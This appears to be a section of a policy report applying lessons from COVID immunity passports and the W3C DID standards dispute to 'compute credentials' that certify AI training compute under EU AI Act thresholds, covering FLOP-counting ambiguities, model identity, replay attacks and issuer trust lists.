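Halpin's larger complaint is that the design has no explicit threat model, a list of what the system must protect, who might attack it and what they can do. Attackers of this app might include a worker who borrows a colleague's phone, a pharmacist who sells certificates, an employer who copies the codes, and a member of the blockchain consortium who watches when new hashes arrive. The photo guards against the borrowed phone. Checking the pharmacist's registration keeps out impostors but doesn't stop a registered pharmacist from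 selling certificates. Halpin concludes that the designers considered only a weak attacker who passively reads data and does not track changes on the blockchain or reuse a copied certificate.

The design has a table comparing paper and digital certificates, but no threat model. The entry for whether a digital certificate is secure reads "Yes if modern encryption used", without specifying which encryption or what it would protect against. Eisenstadt and colleagues promise that zero-knowledge proofs will let workers reveal only a test result. They explain such proofs in general terms but don't give a protocol for the app.

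Halpin calls this "cryptography theater", an appeal to cryptography "without a concrete specification or protocol" to claim security that may not exist. It need not involve dishonesty, and Halpin accepts that the designers of the W3C standards may have done their best. The term would also apply if a developer advertised its FLOP total as "cryptographically verified" without explaining who counted the operations or what cheating the method could detect.

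### Three browser makers against DID 1.0

Halpin was an outside critic, but a year later some of W3C's own members made a similar complaint about DIDs. In August 2021 the working group submitted DID 1.0 for approval as a standard. Forty member companies agreed and three objected, according to a letter quoted by Hardman on a W3C mailing list. The three were Google, Apple and Mozilla, all of which make web browsers.

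*14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, Reed and Sabadello's notes of a meeting about the dispute, reproduces the objections. One is headed "Anonymous" but must be Apple's, since the other two are labelled with their companies' names.

| Company | Main objection | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nobody can judge DIDs without also reviewing the DID methods, and all of those were still "provisional" | At least three methods ready to become standards |
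| Apple | There is no method that works "out of the box" | At least one interoperable method, preferably in the standard itself |
| Mozilla | DIDs lack practical interoperability, and some methods waste energy or depend on a single server | A return to draft status |

Conforming to DID 1.0 does not guarantee interoperability, meaning that programs from different makers can work together. A cloud company might sign a compute credential with a `did:sov` identifier while the regulator's software supports only `did:web`. Both programs could conform to the standard, but the regulator could not find the company's key. Mozilla complained that the standard left this whole problem to a "registry of 50+ 'methods'", and that people had more incentive to add a method than to make their software work with an existing one.

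Google and Mozilla pointed out that the 1994 standard for URLs defined ten schemes at the same time, so programmers knew how to follow real addresses as well as write them. Microsoft, which had already implemented DIDs, supported approval but wanted the group to define one method that all DID software would have to support.

Sporny (2021), an editor of the standard, replied that the group had done the job W3C gave it. Early proposals for its charter had included standard methods, but several W3C members objected, so the final charter ruled them out. The group's task was to make every method use the same syntax and data format. Developers had submitted implementations of 47 methods to a test of 137 requirements, and the vast majority passed for all the features they had implemented. The registry listed 112 methods, more than twice as many as Mozilla had suggested. Sporny wasn't worried, because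 there were 346 registered schemes for web addresses and similar identifiers, and most people had settled on a few. He expected DID methods to consolidate in the same way, and said many developers were already choosing `did:key` and `did:web`.

The charter is a good defence of the working group but a weaker one of the standard, because a verifier who can't look up a key has the same problem whoever was responsible for the omission.

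Google was not satisfied with the two popular DID methods, `did:key` and `did:web`, according to Sporny (2021), who met people from the company in October and wrote a summary that they checked. The owner of a `did:key` identifier can't replace its key, and `did:web` depends on domain names and a web server. Google wanted three more decentralised methods in addition to these. It also wanted better documentation, since no diagram showed how DIDs, credentials and the other components worked together when a verifier checked a signature.

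*Fwd* (Le Hegaret, 2022), a forwarded email exchange between W3C and Google, contains Google's most persuasive reply. Google argued that programs using `did:key` or `did:web` did work together, but only because their developers relied on documents outside the standard. It also called the comparison with 346 schemes unfair, because those had accumulated over almost 30 years. When URLs first became a standard there were about 15 schemes, against 112 DID methods at the same stage. Le Hegaret, replying for W3C, accepted this comparison as "fair and appropriate". By this point Google no longer insisted on "truly decentralized" methods and asked only that the group standardise some that it considered good.

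### The Director's decision

On 30 June 2022, W3C's Director overruled the objections after considering input from the objectors, the working group and W3C's Technical Architecture Group, according to W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022). Ralph Swick signed the decision for Tim Berners-Lee, then the Director.

The Daily Swig's *Decentralized Identifiers* quotes some of Swick's reasons. He found no lack of proof that programmers could implement the core specification. He also argued that, in the history of internet standards, later work often improved a first version, which was "a feature, not a flaw", and that the community should judge how long to use a technology before updating it. But he gave the objectors part of what they wanted by saying that the working group "should" deliver one or more standard DID methods in its next charter period and demonstrate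 interoperable implementations. Andrieu (2023) quotes this passage in a response to W3C's "Call for Review".

This decision was defensible for a data format, because the 47 tested methods showed that people could write DID documents in the same way. But it left the objectors' practical complaint for later, and the editors disagreed about what to do next. In The Daily Swig's *W3C launches Decentralized Identifiers as a web standard*, Sporny said the next step was to standardise methods, while Drummond Reed, another editor, said the group preferred to let the market reduce their number.

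### Four years of argument over methods

W3C's attempt to follow the Director's advice started another dispute. When a draft charter allowed work on methods, Andrieu, who edited the group's use-case documents, lodged a formal objection, arguing that W3C would undermine decentralisation by choosing official methods and that the group should instead standardise the lookup step, called DID resolution. Grant (2023) warned that members would fight endlessly over whose method came first. In a poll, 40 respondents supported sending the charter to W3C's members and six opposed it. W3C staff told Andrieu that the Director's use of "should" did not make the advice a requirement.

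W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024) listed DID resolution among the group's deliverables. The group has since concentrated on resolution and has not produced a standard method. In July 2026, with the charter running out, one of the group's chairs proposed that it work on resolution alone (minutes published by W3C, 2026).

ToIP's *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* (2025), from the digital-identity group Trust over IP, put the number of methods at more than 200 and said that the market "did not decide" among them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation had begun to review methods and recommend those with a reasonable level of security. The first was `did:webvh`, and three others were due to follow within weeks. A recommendation would help a regulator choose a method, but it is not a W3C standard. Halpin warned governments not to mistake the foundation's documents, among others,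 for standards.

On this point, the objectors' prediction has so far been more accurate than Sporny's. The practical remedy is for a regulator to require everyone who issues compute credentials to use one method, such as `did:web`. This would work within one jurisdiction, though a foreign regulator might choose a different method.

### Repairs to signatures and contexts

W3C has answered the criticism about canonicalisation. It published a standard method for RDF, RDF Dataset Canonicalization, in May 2024. A year later, alongside version 2.0 of the data model, it published standards for signatures. Each signature now names a "cryptosuite", which fixes both the canonicalisation method and the signature algorithm. For example, `eddsa-rdfc-2022` canonicalises the RDF graph, while `eddsa-jcs-2022` puts the JSON text into a standard order without using graphs. A verifier's program may still lack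 the right suite, but it can identify the one required. These full standards replace Halpin's "Linked Data Proofs" draft, and W3C's *2026* (2026), a page of news items, lists first drafts of their version 1.1.

The fix for linked documents is less complete. Data model 2.0 includes a hash of its main context file, and software must treat that file as already retrieved instead of fetching it from the web. The candidate version of DID 1.1 also has a published hash for its context, according to PPC Land's *W3C pushes DIDs v1.1 to implementations* (2026). But these hashes protect only W3C's own vocabulary. Issuers can add hashes for other linked files but don't have to. Anyone who publishes a compute vocabulary would need to pin its contents with hashes too, as EQTY Lab does when it refers to its contexts by hash.

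W3C has also improved how verifiers check a holder. The signature on a presentation can now cover the verifier's fresh number, which the 2020 sketch left unsigned. The standard still leaves each verifier to decide how to connect the holder's key to a real person or company.

### What DID resolution settles

The resolution specification is the most likely to answer the browser makers' objections. *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v1* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2026) defines a common way for software to request a DID document and receive the result. The draft of 28 November 2026 sets stricter conditions for becoming a standard than DID 1.0 had to meet. Each test implementation must support at least two openly specified methods, and more than one implementation must support each of those methods. Meeting these conditions would demonstrate the practical interoperability that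 Google and Mozilla found missing in 2021, although the methods need not be standards themselves.

The specification is still a candidate, and its least settled part is dereferencing, which verifiers need so that software can follow an address ending in something like `#key-1` to one key in a DID document. In August, PPC Land counted five warnings that the group might change or remove parts of the text, most of them about dereferencing. The November draft still has a warning on the definition of dereferencing. Each method's own specification still sets out the steps for contacting a particular blockchain or website.

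A DID address can include a `versionTime` parameter to request the document as it stood on an earlier date. A regulator checking a year-old compute credential would find this useful, because the issuer may have changed its keys since. But Sabadello and Zagidulin's draft doesn't specify what software must do if an address contains the parameter twice. Suppose one copy gives a date in March, the other gives a date in September, and the issuer changed its key in June. A program that uses the first date would retrieve the old key, and one that uses the second would retrieve the new key, so the two programs could reach opposite conclusions about the same signature. The draft suggests rejecting such an address but does not require it. Programmers do now know about this problem, which was often not true of the gaps Halpin found in 2020.

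### A threat model for credentials about people

W3C published the first draft of a general threat model for credentials in January 2026, more than six years after the first version of the credentials standard. The immediate reason was a plan for browsers to pass credentials between websites and digital wallets. W3C explained in the draft that its staff and members had also noticed there was no general analysis of the threats to security, privacy and human rights.

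The June version, W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026), contains much of what Halpin wanted. It maps how data move between issuer, holder, verifier and registry, marks each point where control passes from one party to another, and links every threat to possible responses. The first threat listed is "Verifiability confused with truth", in which a verifier takes a valid signature as evidence that the claims are correct. The model also covers collusion, such as an issuer and a verifier combining their records to track a holder's activity.

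Halpin's charge that the standards lacked a proper security review is therefore only partly answered. W3C's Security Interest Group has endorsed the threat model, but W3C as a whole has not, and the document is still a draft. It analyses what could go wrong and does not prove that a particular system is secure. The DID group did ask W3C's privacy and security reviewers to examine DID 1.0, and according to Reed and Sabadello it addressed all the reviewers' feedback. But those reviewers could not assess methods outside the standard.

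W3C's threat model would need substantial changes to apply to compute credentials. It covers credentials for people, especially government-issued ones, and one of its central concerns is protecting the holder from issuers and verifiers who collect too much information. Although it treats every role, including the holder, as a possible source of threats, the holder of a compute credential is the AI developer, the party with the strongest motive to deceive the regulator.

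## Specifying what "compute used as declared" means

Two programs can read identical data from a compute credential while their users disagree about how much computing the developer did. A signature protects the text "8.3 × 10^24 FLOP" from alteration, but it doesn't specify which operations the issuer counted, over what period or for which model. Honest people could disagree on each of these, and a developer near a legal threshold could choose whichever reading gives the lower figure without signing anything false.

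### One credential, read two ways

The credential below describes the 30-day run. The cloud company Larkfield, the model Heron-1 and the field names are all invented.

| Field | Entry | One honest reading | Another honest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Larkfield | Larkfield measured the compute itself | Larkfield signed a figure from the developer |
| Subject | Heron-1 | The weights at the end of this run | The product sold under that name after further training |
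| Run | Run 417 | The steps that led to the final weights | Every step, including those lost in crashes |
| Hardware | 8,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second | Chips reserved for the job | Chips working at any one time |
| Period | 1–30 March 2026 | The rental period | The time the training program was running |
| Compute | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP | This run only | All the training behind the model |
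| Data commitment | A Merkle root | All the data the developer prepared | The data the program read |
| Weights hash | `9f2c…` | The full-size file saved after training | The compressed file that customers download |
| Evidence | "Audit passed" | An auditor checked the FLOP total | An auditor checked the number of chips |
| Policy version | "EU guidelines, 2025" | The consultation draft of April | The final text of July |
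| Status | "Valid" | Larkfield hasn't withdrawn the credential | The model still complies with the rules |

Some of these conflicts are minor. If the rental lasted 30 days and the program ran for 29, the two readings of the period differ by about 3%.

Combining fields that follow different readings also causes errors. Operators of large clusters keep spare machines ready, so perhaps only 7,600 of the 8,000 chips were working at any one time. The run then achieved 40% of the peak speed of the reserved chips, or 42% of the peak speed of the working ones. A regulator who multiplied 42% by 8,000 chips would get 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5% too much. The data commitment can mislead in the same way. If the developer prepared 15 trillion tokens but stopped after 13.8 trillion, an estimate from the committed data would be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

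The readings of the compute, subject and policy fields can differ by much more, enough to move a model across a legal threshold.

### From chips and seconds to FLOP

The estimate of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 30-day run comes from this formula:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for estimating compute for the AI Act.

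A cloud company might reasonably leave utilisation out of its compute figure, because it sells chip time and charges the same however heavily the customer uses the chips. A run that performs 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes up enough capacity for 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are honest answers to "how much compute did you use?", and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between them. The Commission's formula includes utilisation, so the lower figure is the right one under the AI Act. But if the credential's label is only "compute used", a regulator can't tell which figure the issuer gave.

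*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives both figures for the larger model, with 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP as its actual compute and 7.1 × 10^23 as the most its chips could have done. Both are far below 10^25, so the choice between them made no difference to the model's legal status. The assumed utilisation had a bigger effect on the estimate. The developer used a separate value for each stage of training, measured on a smaller model, and got a total 2.2 times as high as it would have by assuming 30% throughout.

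"Utilisation" is ambiguous. Monitoring tools often report the share of time in which a chip was running any program, whereas the formula uses the share of peak speed that the chip achieved. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still reach only 40% of its peak speed. Entering 95% in the formula would give 2.0 × 10^25 for the 30-day run. Published values vary widely. *EngGPT2* (2026), another developer's report, gives 21% of peak for the main training phase, 14% and 8% for two later phases, and less than 10% for post-training, when chips spend much of their time generating text or waiting for each other. *Thomson* uses 85% for one stage, which would be exceptionally high as a share of peak speed.

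A developer can avoid the problem of utilisation by counting operations from the model's design, but this count is also uncertain. The calculation usually uses six operations per parameter per token, but according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, the real number is typically between five and eight. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 13.8 trillion tokens, that range gives a total between 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

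Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when it needs them, which raises the number of operations. If it recomputes all of them, the six operations become about eight. A counter on the chip would record the extra work, but under the Commission's guidelines developers *need not* include it. A developer could therefore report either 8.3 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 for the same run and follow the guidelines in both cases.

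### What the European Commission counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission says that developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines applies this rule to particular cases:

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
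| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Need not |
| Research that helped only by teaching people something | Need not |
| Failed experiments in generating synthetic data | Need not |
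| Training the larger model that a distilled model learns from | Need not |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Need not |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Need not |

In the Commission's example of the rule on synthetic data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose Heron-1's developer did this on a large scale, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate the samples it kept and 2 × 10^24 to generate all of them. The guidelines require adding the second figure to the main run, for a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding only the first would give 8.5 × 10^24. However, if the experiment had failed and the developer had kept none of the samples, it could have left out all of this compute.

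The annex has no rule for a main training run that crashes. Developers save the weights regularly, and after a crash they resume from the last saved copy and repeat the lost steps. The lost steps contributed nothing to the finished model, which is a reason to leave them out of the count. But the Commission wants developers to include any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and the lost steps did update the parameters for a while.

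"Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. For the 10^25 threshold, it means the cumulative total, but for models outside the systemic-risk class, it means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes generating synthetic data. The narrower figure applies to a second threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission usually treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. An issuer could correctly put either figure in a field called `trainingCompute`.

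The guidelines also let developers use any estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8.3 × 10^24 in good faith might have used as much as 1.08 × 10^25. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. This margin makes sense for the estimate developers are supposed to make before the main run starts, but it is harder to justify for a credential that an issuer signs after the run, when the logs are available.

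When a developer notifies the Commission that it has crossed the threshold, it should give its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. That description would be worth including in a credential too, because the figure means little without it.

The rules also change, so "EU guidelines, 2025" is too vague for the policy field. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models. The final text raised it to 10^23 three months later. *EngGPT2* reports 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and classifies its model as general-purpose. That total is above the draft threshold and below the final one, though the Commission allows exceptions both above and below the threshold.

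The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 partly because technical standards were missing. At that point the Commission had not yet requested any formal standards for general-purpose models, so developers had no formal standard for counting compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes this necessary. A credential should remain meaningful after such a change, but one that records only "below the EU threshold" will become ambiguous as soon as the threshold moves.

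### Thresholds on a cluster's speed

Other regimes may need different numbers. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set separate thresholds for training runs and clusters. The cluster threshold applied to cloud companies hosting clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

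The Heron-1 cluster has a combined peak of 8 × 10^18 operations per second, only 8% of that threshold. A cluster at the American threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would pass the EU threshold in about three days, but the American rule would have covered it even if it were idle. An issuer could show compliance with such a rule by certifying the number of chips, their peak speed and the network, but not by certifying a FLOP total.

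Proposed international agreements have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a threshold can refer to total FLOP, FLOP per second or other measures such as total processing performance. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the values it handles, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The Commission counts the two equally. A regulator could convert a figure from one rule to the other only if the credential also recorded the number format. The format affects the hardware field too, because many chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit.

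### A run, a checkpoint or a released model

An immunity passport described a person, who was recognisably the same before and after the test. A model is harder to identify, because "Heron-1" could refer to the 30-day run, to a checkpoint (the weights saved at one moment) or to a released product that the developer updates every few weeks without changing its name.

The European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run and including everything the developer later does to it. The AI Office's narrower draft treated a developer's own modification as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the relevant threshold (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic risk). The final version suits a rule about cumulative compute. But no single file corresponds to "the model", and a credential from March may understate the total after more fine-tuning in June.

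Merged models show why a credential for a single run is not enough. A developer can average the weights of two models using almost no compute. A credential for that operation alone would record only that small amount, but the Commission also counts the training of both originals. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The total is less clear if both originals started from one base model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each then received another 10^24. Counting the base model once gives 7 × 10^24, while counting it twice gives 1.2 × 10^25. Counting it once is more sensible, but the annex doesn't address the question.

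In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student 2 × 10^24, plus 10^24 to generate private training text. The student's total under the guidelines is 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although the student may have acquired many of its abilities from a model far above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the techniques developers could use to get around compute thresholds. A credential for the student could be accurate in every field and still give a regulator a poor idea of what the student can do, unless it also identified the teacher.

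When a company fine-tunes another company's model, the guidelines usually make it responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron-1, a third is about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the modified model's total training compute would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. On a plain reading, neither company would have to notify the Commission, because the second company is below its one-third limit and Heron-1's developer doesn't have to count compute that someone else used for their own purposes.

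A compute credential could be particularly useful to companies that modify models. If they don't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third limit with a fixed one. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the fixed limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22, which is about one-eightieth of the limit based on Heron-1's actual compute. Heron-1's developer could spare many of these companies the duties of a provider by giving them a reliable figure.

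A credential would probably work best if it covered one exact set of weights, identified by a hash, and linked to the credentials for whatever those weights came from. A regulator could then follow the links, count each ancestor once and add up the compute under its own rules.

### Copied credentials and swapped models

In a replay attack, someone copies a genuine message and uses it again. Halpin argued that the antibody-test app designed by Eisenstadt and colleagues was vulnerable to replay attacks because showing a certificate didn't require a secret key. A dishonest employer could scan a worker's certificate, keep a copy and give it to a relative. The copy would include both signatures and match the hash on the blockchain, so only the photo or an identity check would expose the relative.

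The usual defence is to make the holder sign a fresh challenge, which somebody who has only copied the credential can't do. This doesn't stop a holder from lending out the key or signing a challenge for somebody else.

The rightful holder of a compute credential is the party most likely to misuse it. Heron-1's developer could present the genuine Heron-1 credential alongside Heron-2, a model that took three times as much compute. The developer has the right key, so it would pass any challenge.

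A weights hash is a better defence against this, because Heron-2's weights wouldn't match it. But many companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model only over the internet, so the regulator has no file to hash.

Honest changes also break the hash match. Developers often compress the weights before release by storing each number with fewer bits, and even splitting one file into two changes the hashes. A mismatch therefore justifies questions but doesn't prove that the developer swapped the model. The developer could answer with a second signed record that links the compressed file to the original, if someone the regulator trusts has checked the conversion.

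For a model that customers use online, a regulator could combine the two methods. It would send a random number to a server, and attested hardware there would sign the number together with a hash of the weights in use. This would tie the credential to the model running on that server at that moment. The developer could run a different model on its other servers, or load one a minute later, so the regulator would need to choose servers at random and keep checking. The regulator would still need evidence from the training run to show that the run produced those weights.

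### Existing vocabularies for models

C2PA, an industry coalition best known for labels that record how a photo or video was made, already has a way to describe what a model was built from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a model as an asset with "ingredients", such as its files, its training data and any earlier model. Each ingredient can have a web address and a hash. A fine-tuned model has two main ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. If a developer records checkpoints, each is a separate asset that points to the previous checkpoint and to the training data. C2PA's records have their own format, but the same structure would work in a W3C credential.

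The guidance lets developers choose how to describe a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. They can describe it as a fine-tuned model or as one of two models working together, but C2PA has no guidance yet on how to represent models that work together. Developers can also leave out checkpoints and record only the final model if they won't release anything based on those checkpoints.

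C2PA allows developers to add hardware attestation, but the guidance doesn't define fields for FLOP, utilisation or chip-hours. Its examples also mistakenly swap the format labels for the files containing a sample model's structure and its parameters. One entry uses SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same hash. A programmer who copied that example would weaken the link between credential and model.

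Data Leverage, a blog about data and AI, argued in April 2026 for a shared family of formats to link records across the AI supply chain. The four types it proposed cover contributions to training data, evaluations, model outputs and later uses of those outputs, but not compute.

The UN Transparency Protocol (UNTP) provides something different, a way to register a vocabulary and notice if somebody changes it. The protocol uses W3C credentials in supply chains, for example as digital passports for batteries or livestock. An industry can extend it with terms of its own. UNTP's *How to Register an Extension* describes the procedure in version 0.7.0, which was open for public review until 13 July 2026:

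1. The extension's owner sets up a DID, typically with the `did:web` method, and publishes three documents. A schema lists the fields a credential can or must contain, a context links each field name to a definition, and a vocabulary contains the definitions.
2. The owner publishes at least one sample credential of each type, then signs a registration credential that gives the addresses of the samples and the three documents.
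3. Software at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which runs the register, downloads everything, hashes the three documents and runs a series of checks. Every field must have a definition, and the extension must not redefine UNTP's own terms. Good samples must pass, and any samples that the owner has deliberately made faulty must fail.
4. The software typically repeats the checks every week. Owners must never edit a published version, so if a hash has changed, the software reports a failure. To change a definition, the owner has to publish a new version at a new address.

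This would catch an owner who quietly changed the definition of `trainingCompute` from the final run to the whole project. Detection might take up to a week and would help only verifiers who consulted the register.

A more serious limit is that the checks can establish that a term has a definition, but not that the definition is clear. The definition "the compute used to train the model" would pass despite the ambiguities described above. UNTP accepts proposals without first reviewing their content, and two groups can register different credentials under the same name. Software can tell them apart by their contexts, but a person reading "compute credential" in both might not.

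Single companies can't register UNTP extensions, so EQTY Lab could not register its `ComputeRegistration` record alone. An industry association, standards body or similar group would have to register it and build it on an existing credential type. The Digital Conformity Credential is probably the closest of UNTP's five basic types.

### A minimum profile for compute

A profile is a document that narrows a general standard for a particular use. A profile for compute credentials would have to fix at least the following:

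1. The main figure is the number of operations performed, under a counting rule that the credential identifies by title, date and hash. The capacity of the chips goes in a separate field.
2. Utilisation means the share of peak speed, for a stated number format. The issuer says whether it measured or assumed the value.
3. The figure comes with a lower and an upper bound. To show that a model is below a threshold, the developer needs the upper bound to be below it.
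4. The subject is one exact set of weights. The profile specifies which files to hash and how to combine the hashes.
5. The credential gives the compute for each stage separately, including lost steps, discarded synthetic data and recomputation. It also links to the credentials of any base models, merged models and teachers.
6. The data commitment covers the data that the program read, with repeats, and the period covers the time that the program was running.
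7. The issuer lists which figures it observed itself and which it took from the developer. Any audit result states what the auditor checked and how thoroughly.
8. The status field says only whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. Whether the model complies with the law is a separate claim with its own date.
9. The developer signs a fresh challenge whenever it presents the credential.

The profile should also come with worked examples, as UNTP requires of its extensions. One might give the log of a run that crashed twice, with the correct total, and another might cover a merged model whose parents share a base. Programmers could then test whether their software gives the same answers, and use faulty examples to test whether it rejects what it should.

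The separate figures for each stage are probably the most useful item on the list, because regulators wouldn't have to agree on one counting rule. In the synthetic-data example, Heron-1's credential would show 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 2 × 10^24 for generating text. The Commission would add the two to apply its 10^25 threshold, while a regulator with a narrower rule could use the first figure alone. If either regulator later changed its rule, it could recalculate the total from the old credential.

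Developers could reasonably object that a breakdown by stage would show competitors how they divide compute between pre-training, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. A single total would reveal less, but a regulator would have to accept the issuer's choice of what to count.

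## Who may issue a credential and why a verifier should believe them

Heron-1's credential could follow every rule in such a profile and still come from an issuer that no regulator should believe. Before relying on Larkfield's signature, the regulator needs to know whose key made it, whether anyone has authorised that party to certify training compute, and whether the party is competent and honest. A DID helps only with the first question. Looking up `did:web:larkfield.example` gives the regulator whatever key the domain's owner has published there, but doesn't show whether Larkfield owns any chips.

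Suzuki and Abe point out in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) that even linking a key to a company takes outside evidence, such as a record of who owns the domain. A regulator can pay somebody else to run the checks. But they argue that if it also lets somebody else choose the criteria for accepting an issuer, the regulator can no longer be said to have accepted the credential.

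### Immunity passports without an authority

The sample COVID-19 credential that Halpin reproduces names Stanford Health Care as the testing facility, but the DID in the same issuer field is `did:web:vc.transmute.world`, on a domain of the software company Transmute. A hospital might well pay a software company to sign on its behalf, but nothing in the sample shows that Stanford had agreed to this. An employer's app could fetch Transmute's key, verify the signature and display "Stanford Health Care".

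Eisenstadt and colleagues planned to check each pharmacist's registration with the General Pharmaceutical Council, the British regulator, only when the pharmacist signed up, so an employer who later scanned a certificate wouldn't learn whether the pharmacist was still registered. The blockchain added no medical authority, because the organisations running it were the Open University, the telecoms company BT, the software companies Condatis and Inrupt, and the Chiba Institute of Technology in Japan.

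In 2020 the lawyer Elizabeth Renieris resigned from the technical advisory committee of ID2020, the digital-identity alliance, over its possible involvement in immunity passports. She had co-written a blog post complaining that the COVID-19 Credentials Initiative had no public health experts among its participants, and that no known legal framework governed such credentials clearly enough. Ledger Insights reported that ID2020 responded to her resignation by saying the technology needed "trust frameworks" and legislation, which elected officials and public health officials should help to write. So even the technology's promoters accepted that the authority to issue credentials had to come from outside the software. According to Halpin, ID2020 had by then begun to certify companies' passport products as a "good ID". This certification covered the software and did not authorise any laboratory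 to issue credentials.

### The EU gateway and the SMART Health Cards directory

The EU settled the matter by law. Its Digital COVID Certificate, introduced in the summer of 2021, recorded a vaccination, a negative test or a recovery from infection. Each country decided which hospitals, laboratories and other bodies could issue certificates. The technical side, which Marsella (2021) outlined in a presentation published by the International Telecommunication Union, was fairly simple:

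1. Each country created a national root key and used it to certify the keys that would sign its health certificates.
2. A hospital or laboratory entered the result. Software encoded and signed the data, then compressed the signed result and turned it into a QR code, which the holder could carry on a phone or on paper.
3. Each country sent the matching public keys to a shared gateway and downloaded everyone else's.
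4. A verifier's app kept a copy of these keys, so it could scan a code and check the signature without an internet connection.

The gateway for the EU's COVID certificates held public keys and no health records, so countries could check each other's certificates without exchanging personal data. The system used neither decentralized identifiers (DIDs) nor a blockchain. According to the European Commission (2021), the member states agreed on all the technical specifications and made them openly available. The shared specifications also kept two correct programs from disagreeing about which bytes to sign.

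By October 2021, member states had issued more than 591 million certificates, and 43 countries had joined the system: the 27 EU members, three other countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, and 12 others (European Commission, 2021). The total later passed 2 billion certificates, and the system grew to include 49 countries and territories outside the EU.

A French border guard could accept a certificate from a Portuguese pharmacy without knowing anything about the pharmacy, because the key was on the list and France accepted Portugal's right to put it there. Suzuki and Abe would call this "enumeration", in which a verifier looks for the issuer on an explicit list. A DID would have added little, because the app would have had to look up the pharmacy's key and then still check a list to see whether the pharmacy had permission to issue certificates. Listed issuers could still be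 dishonest. Some pharmacists signed certificates for unvaccinated customers, and each country had to police that itself.

The United States had no national certificate. Many states, pharmacies and hospitals instead issued SMART Health Cards. The format borrows from W3C's data model but identifies the issuer by an ordinary web address. The verifier's app adds a standard ending to that address and downloads a file of public keys. Anyone with a website can publish such a file, so a forger could register a plausible domain and sign cards that pass the check. VCI, a coalition of health and technology organisations, therefore kept a public directory of issuers, which grew to several hundred entries. An app could check issuers against this directory or its own list.

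VCI's directory worked much like the EU's list, but it had less authority because no law required anyone to accept it and a listing was only as reliable as VCI's own checks. Its advantage was that a private coalition could start it without waiting for Congress.

Either arrangement would work for compute credentials. The EU needed keys for health systems serving about 450 million people, whereas a country might need only a few dozen for its large cloud companies and auditors. A regulator could publish those keys on one signed web page, though deciding whose keys to include would be harder.

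### W3C's recognised entities

A single list works less well when the issuer is in another country and the regulator has never heard of it. W3C is developing a standard for linking lists, in which each list is itself a credential. *Recognized Entities v1.0* (Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the problem of compute. A testing laboratory certifies a product for export, but the authorities in the importing country have no relationship with it. The exporting country's accreditation authority therefore issues a credential specifying what the laboratory is competent to certify.

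Suppose a foreign audit firm has signed Heron-1's credential. The regulator doesn't know the firm but accepts the accreditation body in the firm's country.

1. The regulator's program looks for the audit firm's DID among the issuers that the regulator already accepts, and doesn't find it.
2. It follows a link called `recognizedIn` from the credential to the accreditation body's list.
3. It checks the list's signature and dates, and confirms that the audit firm's DID is on the list.
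4. It looks up who issued the list. The regulator accepts the accreditation body, so the search ends. Otherwise the program would follow the next link, until it reached an issuer the regulator accepts or a limit on the number of steps.

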